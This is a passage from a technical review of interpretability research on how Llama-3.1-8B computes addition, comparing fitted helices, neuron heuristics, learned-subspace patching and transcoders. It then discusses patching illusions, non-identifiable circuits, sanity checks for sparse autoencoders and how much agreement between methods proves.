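Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons. It gets 98.0% of sums of two numbers below 100 right when the prompt includes a short introductory line. Every number up to 999 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. Researchers have studied how it does this by fitting formulas to its activations, sorting the neurons of closely related models, patching learned subspaces and training transcoders.

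### Helices and heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for how models represent a number a:

h_a ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

Here h_a is the residual stream at the number's token, C is a fitted matrix, and the four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The shape is called a helix because the first entry grows linearly with a, while the others trace circles, one for each period. For example, 27 and 37 share a position on the first three circles but differ on the fourth and in the first entry.

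Most of the study concerns GPT-J, an older model with simpler neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the new number's activation with the fitted helix's value for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Substituting the original number's real activation raised it by 8.34, and substituting that activation's top nine principal components, which have as many terms as the helix, raised it by 6.13.

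The circles seem to make addition more precise. The numbers also lie almost perfectly along a line in GPT-J's activations (R² = 0.997). But for answers below 100, adding positions on that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. When GPT-J answers with a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases, as one might expect if it relies heavily on a circle with period 10.

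A few attention heads in GPT-J move the helices for a and b to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b and later MLPs turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the one proposed for small networks that add modulo 113. But they couldn't find where the model multiplies sines and cosines, and a circular representation of the sum doesn't show how the model computed it.

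In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix worked well for the two numbers at their own tokens but less well for a + b at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses additional methods, perhaps because its neurons are gated.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that Llama3-8B, the previous version of the model, does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" and no general algorithm. They mainly studied this model, but also GPT-J and two others. Llama3-8B still did arithmetic when they replaced all but 200 neurons in each MLP from layer 16 onwards with average values. About 91% of the remaining neurons fitted at least one simple rule, such as that the result lies in a certain range, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, or has certain digits. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average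 on the prompts the rule covers, and by less on other prompts.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Take a neuron whose activation follows a pure wave in the sum s:

cos(2π(s − 2)/5)

This is 1 when s leaves remainder 2, 0.31 for remainders 1 and 3, and −0.81 for remainders 0 and 4. To check whether a neuron follows a rule, Nikankin and colleagues counted the prompts that fit the rule, took the same number of the neuron's highest-activation prompts, and required 60% of those to fit. The top fifth of this neuron's prompts all have remainder 2, so it passes with a perfect score. The test can't distinguish a heuristic about remainders from one component of a Fourier representation.

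Rules about ranges are harder to reconcile. One neuron in Llama3-8B activates strongly for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. A wave with period 100 would peak again between 250 and 280, so this neuron must use something else, such as a longer wave or the linear part of the helix.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form one mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate rule that slightly raises the logits of some answers. But neurons that are individually imprecise can together perform a precise calculation, as in the small networks that add modulo 59 by approximating an integral. Deciding between these views requires following the sum through the model, which neither study did in Llama-3.1-8B.

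### Learning which subspace to patch

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sums with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. Engels and colleagues had already found that language models represent months as points on a circle, so the model could answer the months question by starting at August and rotating by six months.

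The model's mistakes are an early sign that it doesn't add by rotation. Counting January as 1, its accuracy is 100% when the sum is at most 12 and 55.0% when it is higher, but a rotation should be no harder when it passes December.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching in which training chooses what to patch. Let h_o be the activation on the original prompt and h_c the activation at the same place on another prompt. DAS learns a matrix R with k columns, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and changes the activation to

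h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

This replaces the part of h_o that lies in the k-dimensional subspace with the corresponding part of h_c and leaves the rest of h_o unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, suppose R is the single column (0.6, 0.8), h_o is (1, 2) and h_c is (5, 0). The components of h_o and h_c along R are 2.2 and 3.0, so the patch adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_o, giving (1.48, 2.64). The component along R is now 3.0, and the component perpendicular to R is still 0.4.

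Training adjusts R, with the model frozen, until the patched model gives the answer that a hypothesis predicts. For example, if a subspace holds the starting month, then patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October. Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting point, the offset and the result in each task, using 3,584 pairs of prompts, and tested them on 512 other pairs. In layer 18, counting from 0, the best subspaces at the last token had these success rates:

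| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For addition, the two input columns refer to the first and second numbers. The lower rates in these columns suggest that the model has already partly combined the two numbers.

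After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month falls by about 80 points, so the MLP seems to use up the inputs and produce the result. Patching the whole residual stream, which requires no learned subspace, gives similar timing for all three cyclic tasks. In the weekdays task, the offset reaches the last token around layer 15, and the answer appears there around layer 18.

### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

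Feucht and colleagues found the months on a circle at the starting month's token throughout the model. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared. Their failure to find one earlier is weak evidence by itself, because they searched only the top five principal components and could have missed a smaller circle.

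Feucht and colleagues combined the result subspaces for months and addition, then copied the part of the activation in that combined subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February, which is the 14th month if you count past December. At layer 18, patching from addition worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

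They also patched in the other direction. When they put an activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. The extra 100 may appear because sums of months are always small, so their representation doesn't have to specify the hundreds.

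These results suggest that layer 18 represents more than the final month. The patch produces different numbers for two questions that both have March as the answer if the sum is 3 in one and 15 in the other. On month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time, so the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

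The evidence is weaker for weekdays. To make the patches work, Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 instead of 1. In a later steering experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They don't claim to understand how the model numbers weekdays. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results also makes success more likely.

### Steering the sum

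If the model uses Fourier features of the sum, changing those features should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict sin(2π(a+b)/T) and cos(2π(a+b)/T) from the residual stream at the last token. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These do not include 7, 12 or 24, the periods of the cyclic tasks.

They then used the same probes on the cyclic tasks. If the probes' outputs for some period are ŝ and ĉ, the point (ŝ, ĉ) lies at a distance r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²) from the centre of that circle. To steer towards the sum n, they moved it to

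(αr sin(2πn/T), αr cos(2πn/T))

For "four months after March", the sum is 7, which corresponds to an angle of 252° on the circle with period 10. Steering towards 6 means changing that angle to 216° and moving to the angles for 6 on the other circles. The model should then answer June instead of July.

Averaged over prompts, the answers moved to the intended targets in all four tasks, but only with a scaling factor α of 10, which puts the steered point ten times as far from the centre as the original. Results for individual prompts were noisier, and steering largely failed on "three months after January". The probes therefore found directions that can control the sum, but the experiment doesn't show that features of normal size can determine the answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features may not fully override later computation. Alternatively, the probes may cover only part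 of the representation, so that the rest still encodes the old sum.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons that write into the result subspace. For a neuron with output direction d, they calculated

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

which is 1 if d lies entirely inside the subspace. A random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.06 against the 16-dimensional subspace for addition. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons in layer 18 exceeded it. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

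The activation of each of the 28 neurons is periodic in the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with that period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add together. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. Each period-5 neuron adds its output direction, scaled by its activation, and the total points roughly towards 144°, two fifths of the way round the circle.

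Two of the neurons have period 2 and indicate whether the sum is even or odd. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This helps explain why the model uses circles with short periods as well as long ones. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on a circle with period 100, but 180° apart on a circle with period 2.

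The gates may explain how the model multiplies, because a gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. In one of them, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset leaves remainder 1. Such neurons could approximate the products in the trigonometric identities. On plain addition prompts, however, both readings depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

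To test how much the 28 neurons matter, Feucht and colleagues measured the model's accuracy with all other neurons in this MLP set to zero, with the 28 themselves set to zero, and with the signs of their activations reversed:

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
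| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition, 1–100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of the MLP and account for most of its contribution to performance on these tasks. When only these neurons are kept, the drop in performance on addition comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

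Feucht and colleagues also give figures for longer offsets. For months, keeping only the 28 neurons raised accuracy from 64.93% to 70.8%. They label this row as offsets 13 to 24, but it probably covers offsets 1 to 24, because 64.93% matches 187 correct answers out of the 288 prompts in that wider range and doesn't match any whole number out of the 144 prompts with offsets 13 to 24.

Setting the neurons to zero also lowered accuracy on reworded questions. For one version of the weekday question, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 50.0%.

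The 28 neurons are consistent with the much larger number that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Feucht and colleagues changed only one MLP, while Nikankin and colleagues reduced every MLP in the second half of the model at once. The model still gets 24.1% of sums right without the 28 neurons, so other parts must contribute to addition. Both earlier accounts are therefore partly right for Llama-3.1-8B. Single neurons follow simple rules about remainders, but they also combine, circle by circle, into a representation of the sum.

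### The same neurons in a transcoder

A transcoder trained on the same layer should have latents for these neurons if it describes the layer faithfully. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked three transcoders for layer 18, selecting latents the way the neurons were selected, by how much they write into the result subspace for addition. They found 50, 48 and 87 latents, with the same Fourier periods as the neurons.

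They tested the set of 87, which comes from a public transcoder with 131,072 latents. Of these, 63 write in nearly the same direction as one of the 28 neurons and have similar activations across the grid of possible sums. The other 24 match less well, and only ten of them are active on addition prompts at all. The researchers then subtracted what the latents contribute to the MLP's output:

| Change to the model | Accuracy on addition |
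|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Remove all 87 latents' contributions | 30.6% |
| Remove only the 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 23.6% |

Removing the 87 latents does almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of this mechanism. The study's main text describes the fall to 30.6% as the effect of removing latents that copy neurons, but that figure comes from removing the full set. Removing only the closely matching latents causes a much smaller fall.

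Shabalin and Piotrowski call the other 24 latents artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But if they did nothing, removing them along with the 63 would leave accuracy at 75.2%. They probably contain part of the same signal as the 63. Losing that part does no harm while the right answer scores well above the others, but it can lower accuracy once the 63 are gone. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also look unimportant when tested alone.

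### Could the patches create their own pathway?

The neurons and the latents were both selected using a subspace that DAS had learned. Patching such a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

A small network shows how this can happen. For an input x, let the hidden state be (x, 0, x), and let the output be

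y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network gets its answer from h₃. It ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero without patching. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3, adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden state (3, 0, 3). The result is (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. The patch takes information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to activate h₂. The correct output could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x. DAS could learn this direction because its training rewards only the right output.

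Makelov, Lange and Nanda found cases like this in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. But they also described a successful use of subspace patching in the indirect-object task, where earlier circuit analysis had located the information. They advised looking for further evidence that the model uses the subspace.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their subspaces. Atticus Geiger is also a developer of DAS and a senior author of *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Despite these objections, the three-number network still shows that a successful patch doesn't prove that the model uses the patched direction.

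In Llama-3.1-8B, the 28 neurons are the best evidence against the objection. They write into the result subspace on ordinary prompts, without any patching, whereas h₂ in the small network is zero on every normal input. The amount they write changes with the sum, and setting them to zero lowers accuracy on all four tasks, so what they write affects the answer. Feucht and colleagues used the subspace to choose the neurons, so this evidence is not completely independent, and setting neurons to zero can disturb a model in unnatural ways. But the neurons' periods and activations did not have to form such a regular pattern, and keeping only these neurons preserved most of the accuracy.

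Training on the months task rewarded only the names of months, yet an activation patched from a months question into an addition prompt produced numbers such as 14. This shows that the sum is present when the model answers a months question. It doesn't show that the model uses the sum to find the month, since the sum could be as irrelevant as h₁ is in the small network. Patching from addition into months shows that later layers can convert a sum into a month, though they might not normally do so. The model's mistakes suggest that they normally do, because it goes wrong on larger numbers in much the same way with patched sums as on ordinary questions.

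Steering is the weakest answer to the objection, because features at ten times their normal size are outside the range that later layers usually receive and could easily activate pathways that are otherwise unused.

A more direct test would swap only the activations of the 28 neurons between a months prompt and an addition prompt, without using a learned subspace for the patch. Tracing the conversion from 14 to February through the later layers would also help, but Feucht and colleagues left that for future work.

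## Where the methods agree, where they conflict, and what agreement proves

In each of the eight cases, different methods agreed on something important and left something else in dispute. The last column of the table gives the test that a wrong account would have been least likely to pass.

| Network | Methods | Agreement | Conflict | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's recurrent networks | Weights, linear regions, ablation | Some neurons track running maxima | Whether the order of the two largest numbers matters | Error rate of the 10-parameter model, deduced from its weights |
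| Toy networks | Transcoders, parameter decomposition | Per-layer transcoders find the built-in XOR circuit | Cross-layer transcoders merge its two steps | Recovery of known parts |
| Modular addition | Weights, activations, ablation, proofs | A few frequencies carry the numbers | Clock or pizza | Removing any key frequency raises the loss; removing the rest lowers it |
| InceptionV1 | Weights, images, SAEs, regions | Curve detectors exist | Many detectors or one circular feature | Handmade detectors replace the learned ones at little cost |
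| GPT-2 small | Patching, SAEs, transcoders | Which heads carry the start year | Where and how the model compares years | The year circuit alone keeps 89% of the score |
| 67-million-parameter model | Parameter decomposition, transcoders | Similar loss when trained on the same target | Six parts or 150 for one prediction | Ablating one query part weakens attention to recent tokens in several heads |
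| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoders, neurons, Jacobians | Many late latents copy neurons | What the other latents represent | About 90% of the copies return in a second run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fitted helices, neurons, patching, transcoders | Periodic features of the sum | One mechanism or many heuristics | 28 neurons preserve most of one MLP's contribution |

The methods' agreements are mostly about which quantities or parts matter, while their conflicts are more often about how many parts there are and how the network combines them.

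### Why the accounts conflict

Some conflicts arise because the methods describe different things. For example, an SAE would describe the hidden state of ARC's hand-built network as two features, while the weights show that the network uses them as one signed number. One can check for this by trying to derive one account from the other. In Llama, the circular account predicts the heuristics about remainders but predicts those about ranges less easily, so part of that conflict remains.

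Other conflicts come from different standards of faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness from "explanatory faithfulness", its name for mechanistic faithfulness. Six parts of the 67-million-parameter model are enough to predict "her" by the behavioural standard but not by the mechanistic one. Scoring both methods in the same way can show whether the difference in standards causes the conflict. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the model's final output, the advantage of parameter decomposition disappeared.

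The choice of inputs can also produce conflicting results. In an online discussion of the work by Miller and colleagues, a reader pointed out that "mean ablation" is undefined until the dataset is specified. Unlike an average over web text, an average over indirect-object prompts preserves the information that a name comes next. Two researchers could therefore both use mean ablation on GPT-2 small and find different circuits.

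One of the accounts has to be wrong only when a method creates an artefact. Examples include the merged steps in the cross-layer transcoder and the patches in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that produce the right output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Artefacts are hard to recognise outside toy networks. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder places the comparison of years earlier, and it isn't clear whether this is an artefact.

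### One small network, several correct circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that more than one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria for a good explanation, which means the explanation is not identifiable in the statistical sense. They searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks, such as one trained to compute XOR. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activations, more than one algorithm matched.

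A hand-made network shows how this can happen. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

The network answers "true" if y is above ¼. When exactly one input is 1, each half of the formula contributes ½ and y is 1. Otherwise, both halves contribute 0. Keeping only h₁ and h₂ gives the right answer on all four inputs, and so does keeping only h₃ and h₄. Neither pair works if it loses a neuron, so both circuits are minimal, and they share no neurons. The first circuit compares the inputs, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two.

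Even the first circuit can be read in two ways. The sum h₁ + h₂ could represent "one input but not the other" or the distance |a − b|. These are the same when the inputs are zeros and ones, and differ only on other inputs, such as 0.3.

More detailed tests do better here. With a = 1 and b = 0, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from a = b = 1 sets both to zero. The output falls from 1 to ½, but the answer is still "true", so the first circuit is sufficient but not necessary. The complete explanation is that the network does both calculations.

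*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which shares three authors with the XOR study, puts the problem in general terms. An explanation e answers questions q about a network, such as what it would output after a certain ablation. Its error is the average

L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where D measures how far apart the answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If the only questions are whether the four answers are right, both circuits above have an error of zero. Dropping questions can't break such a tie, but adding questions about patching can.

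The study distinguishes two sources of ties. One is underspecification, where the method allows so many forms of explanation that several fit the same data. The remedy is to restrict the allowed forms. The other is overdetermination, where the network really has several pathways that are each sufficient, as in the example. The remedy there is to use more targeted interventions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show how severe underspecification can be. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the algorithm's variables to the network's activations and checking that interventions on the two have matching effects. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped to any network if the map can be any function. A match is therefore informative only if the map is restricted,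 and most studies require it to be linear. The learned subspaces in Llama meet this requirement, so their results depend on the model storing the sum linearly.

### Can better tests break the ties?

An online series repeated the XOR experiment with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its fourth part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, used patching to choose between circuits that had tied on their outputs. Patching the circuits themselves still left several that were both sufficient and necessary. Another test patched everything outside the circuit. For a correct circuit, restoring the rest of the network should not restore the right answer, and corrupting the rest should not destroy it. One set of neurons scored highest on this test. But versions of this circuit with the same neurons and different connections still tied, and the series proposes studying the weights next.

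*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined when ties arise in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a single circuit. Task complexity mattered more, and networks trained on simpler tasks had more redundant circuits. Language models are far wider but also have much harder tasks, so it isn't clear how often ties would arise in them.

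Preferring the simplest explanation helps only sometimes. Both circuits in the hand-made example have two neurons, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remained in the XOR study even among the minimal ones. *Evaluating Explanations* points to another criterion, whether an explanation unifies related behaviours. Methods for finding circuits rarely favour explanations that do. In GPT-2 small, for example, a single account of what heads 5.5 and 6.9 do in both known circuits would be better than two separate accounts.

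A network runs some particular computation whether or not our tests can identify it. This makes identifiability more important, because anyone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. A high score for one explanation is little evidence against a rival that nobody has tested, so researchers need to name a rival and find an intervention or measurement on which the two differ, as Zhong and colleagues did for the clock and pizza algorithms.

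### What SAEs find in random networks

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people. Because a standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A similar check in interpretability is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

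Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced either all the weights or all except the embeddings with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models' actual weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that tokens had no stable identity.

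For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, and the researchers tested whether it could use the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with unstable tokens scored near chance. Scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smallest models.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse, because each token is absent from most positions. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then a random matrix W turns it into

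Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can then find easily described latents for particular tokens. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this in toy models, as well as signs that random networks can make activations sparser.

The latents themselves differed in later layers, where those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens while those in the random models still responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore about the scores, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model. A high average interpretability score can come from properties of the text, so it isn't evidence that a dictionary has found what training added.

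Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. Theirs is the control experiment mentioned in the first section. One version fixed the latents' output directions at random values, another fixed the input directions, and a third let the output directions move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were close:

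| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, and 0.6 is one of the thresholds Shabalin and Piotrowski used to call a latent a copy of a neuron. Good scores for this version may therefore partly reflect real learning.

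Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This problem may be harder than the one a real model poses, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs for Gemma had one active latent for every 7 to 29. Still, the results show that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding most of the features.

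Controls like these can help test other claims too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) found that random directions gave results similar to those of a prize-winning study of how models arrange concepts. In InceptionV1, by contrast, region boundaries were denser between classes in the trained network but not in an untrained one, which makes it more likely that training produced the pattern.

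Ablation is somewhat protected against false positives on a random network, because the network has no accuracy to lose. But a random network still produces outputs, and a circuit search can find a small circuit that reproduces them.

### Can activations alone reveal a model's features?

Two networks can have the same activations and use them differently. Let both compute

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

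and let the first output h₁ + h₂, which is |x|, and the second output h₁ − h₂, which is x. An SAE trained on h gets identical data from both. The first network uses only the direction (1, 1) and the second only (1, −1), and nothing in h shows which is which.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, make this kind of argument against methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model and give four ways in which the two can come apart:

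- The data may have structure that the model ignores. If all inputs (x, y) lie on a complicated curve, the activations will too, even in a model that treats x and y as unrelated.
- A dictionary may divide a curve differently from the model. It might use 500 short segments, while later layers read 100 directions that are finer in some places and coarser in others.
- A sparse dictionary may combine features. If later layers read colour and shape separately, an SAE can still prefer latents for "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because only one is active at a time instead of two.
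- Computing a function can leave by-products. Ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x² fill up to ten dimensions, but the next layer reads only one direction.

The last problem gets worse when a layer computes many functions with overlapping sets of neurons. The by-products may look interpretable because they are active on inputs related to the function.

Combining features can be less sparse than keeping them separate. If ten features of one kind and ten of another are active together, separate latents need 20 active at once, while combined latents, one for each pair, need 100, so a well-tuned SAE would separate them. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this but reply that the sparsest description need not be the one the model uses.

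One reader answered that changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected would expose structure that the model ignores. The reply was that researchers often don't know what the correct effect would be, and that a direction close to the right one would also have an effect. Another reader argued that a dictionary of human concepts is valuable even if the model divides them differently, because we can still learn about red from "red square" and "red circle" together. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence works for raw neurons, which represent the activations with no error.

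Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The weights show how a network uses its activations, but finding out what the activations refer to requires data.

The two-network example shows that no method that sees only h can distinguish |x| from x. SAEs can still be a good place to start, as they were for Gurnee and colleagues, whose first step towards finding the curve was finding latents for character counts. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive and that ordinary transcoders have some of the same problems. They made the argument while at Apollo Research, which was then trying to decompose weights directly, and Bushnaq later led the work on the 67-million-parameter model. The decomposition of that model uses the extra information they asked for, but its parts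 still varied considerably between runs.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose an account of a network is as likely to be true as false, and a method confirms a true account with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. A confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, which raises the probability that the account is true from 0.5 to 0.73. A second confirmation, from an independent method with the same rates, raises it to 0.88. But if the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, it was certain to confirm the account once the first had, and the probability stays at 0.73.

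Most pairs of methods are somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that the second method confirms a false account that the first has already confirmed. If it still confirms true accounts with probability 0.8, the final probability is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.3c)

This gives 0.88 for c = 0.3, 0.81 for c = 0.5 and 0.73 for c = 0.8. A disagreement can be more informative than an agreement. If an independent second method fails to confirm the account, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.43, below its value before either method was used.

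These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for the methods discussed here. Researchers could measure them on toy networks with known mechanisms. The rates can be poor, since the interventions that Wu and colleagues repeated seemed to support even an explanation that could not be true of the network. A test provides no evidence if it confirms false explanations as often as true ones.

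Some of the agreements in the eight cases are far from independent. In Llama, an error in the learned subspace would affect both the 28 neurons and the matching transcoder latents. The supervised dictionary for GPT-2 small depended on the circuit it seemed to confirm. The transcoder weights for GPT-2's year comparison and ARC's deduced error rate, which required few or no example inputs, provided stronger support.

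*Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on the website Mechanistic Validity, finds the same weakness in the evidence for those features. Researchers often label a latent from the texts that activate it most and then cite those texts as support for the label. The assessment also notes that an SAE, unlike a probe, constructs the objects it measures. It includes a grid for comparing SAEs from different random starts, probes and weight analysis, but fills in only the comparison between SAEs. Comparisons across methods are rare, but the assessment goes too far in stating that none exist, since the studies of Gemma and Llama compared latents with neurons.

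### Assumptions that the methods share

Methods can also fail together because they share assumptions, most commonly that a network works with fixed directions. SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all return directions, and learned patching returns a subspace. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strongest form of this assumption, that every mechanism breaks down usefully into linear directions that each have a specific function. If a model uses a whole curve as one feature, several of these methods could agree on a set of pieces and all miss the curve.

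Sparsity is another shared assumption. Dictionaries and parameter decomposition both favour parts needed on few inputs, so both could have trouble with mechanisms that are always active. Methods may also share their training text, the language model that writes the labels, or the researcher's first guess about what to look for.

Two sparse dictionaries share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a dictionary and a method with different assumptions. Analyzing linear regions doesn't require features to be sparse, and exact weight analysis doesn't depend on a sample of text. Ablation requires no theory of features, although someone still has to choose what to remove.

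### The case against using many methods

Each additional method takes compute and researchers' time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, which is modest, but researchers also have to label the latents, tune the training and check for artefacts. Time spent describing one behaviour with a fourth method could instead go to a behaviour that nobody has studied.

Having more methods also gives researchers more freedom to report the result they like. Suppose someone tries five independent methods with the rates above and reports only one that confirms the account. At least one method will almost always confirm the account if it is true, but the probability of this is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if it is false. The reported confirmation therefore raises the probability that the account is true only from 0.50 to 0.55. Reporting all five results would avoid this problem.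 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that no rule can stop researchers from choosing a test that favours their explanation, but recommends that they state the choice so that readers can see it.

A more radical view is that researchers should judge a method by whether it helps with a task more than a simple alternative does. Some results in the eight cases support this view. For example, ordinary fine-tuning worked for the emoticon edit, and standard clustering worked on Gemma's neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies in which SAEs did worse than other methods on practical tasks.

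Usefulness is a good standard when the task reveals mistakes. For example, someone who edits emoticons can check the new predictions, so they don't need to know the true mechanism. Usefulness is a weaker standard when the explanation must predict behaviour on inputs that nobody can test beforehand, because a shortcut that works on the test set may fail on them. Task scores also need controls, since a randomised SAE can score almost as well as a trained one.

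These controls can take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotating a layer's activations at random or reinitialising one block doesn't require retraining the model. If there is no real difference, the chance that the real result beats the results from all 20 randomised versions is at most 1 in 21. It would often be better to run such a control on the existing dictionary before training another.

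### Methods that combine approaches

Some methods build a second kind of evidence into the first. WeightLens, introduced in *Circuit Insights*, describes a transcoder latent from the weights and then checks the description by running the model:

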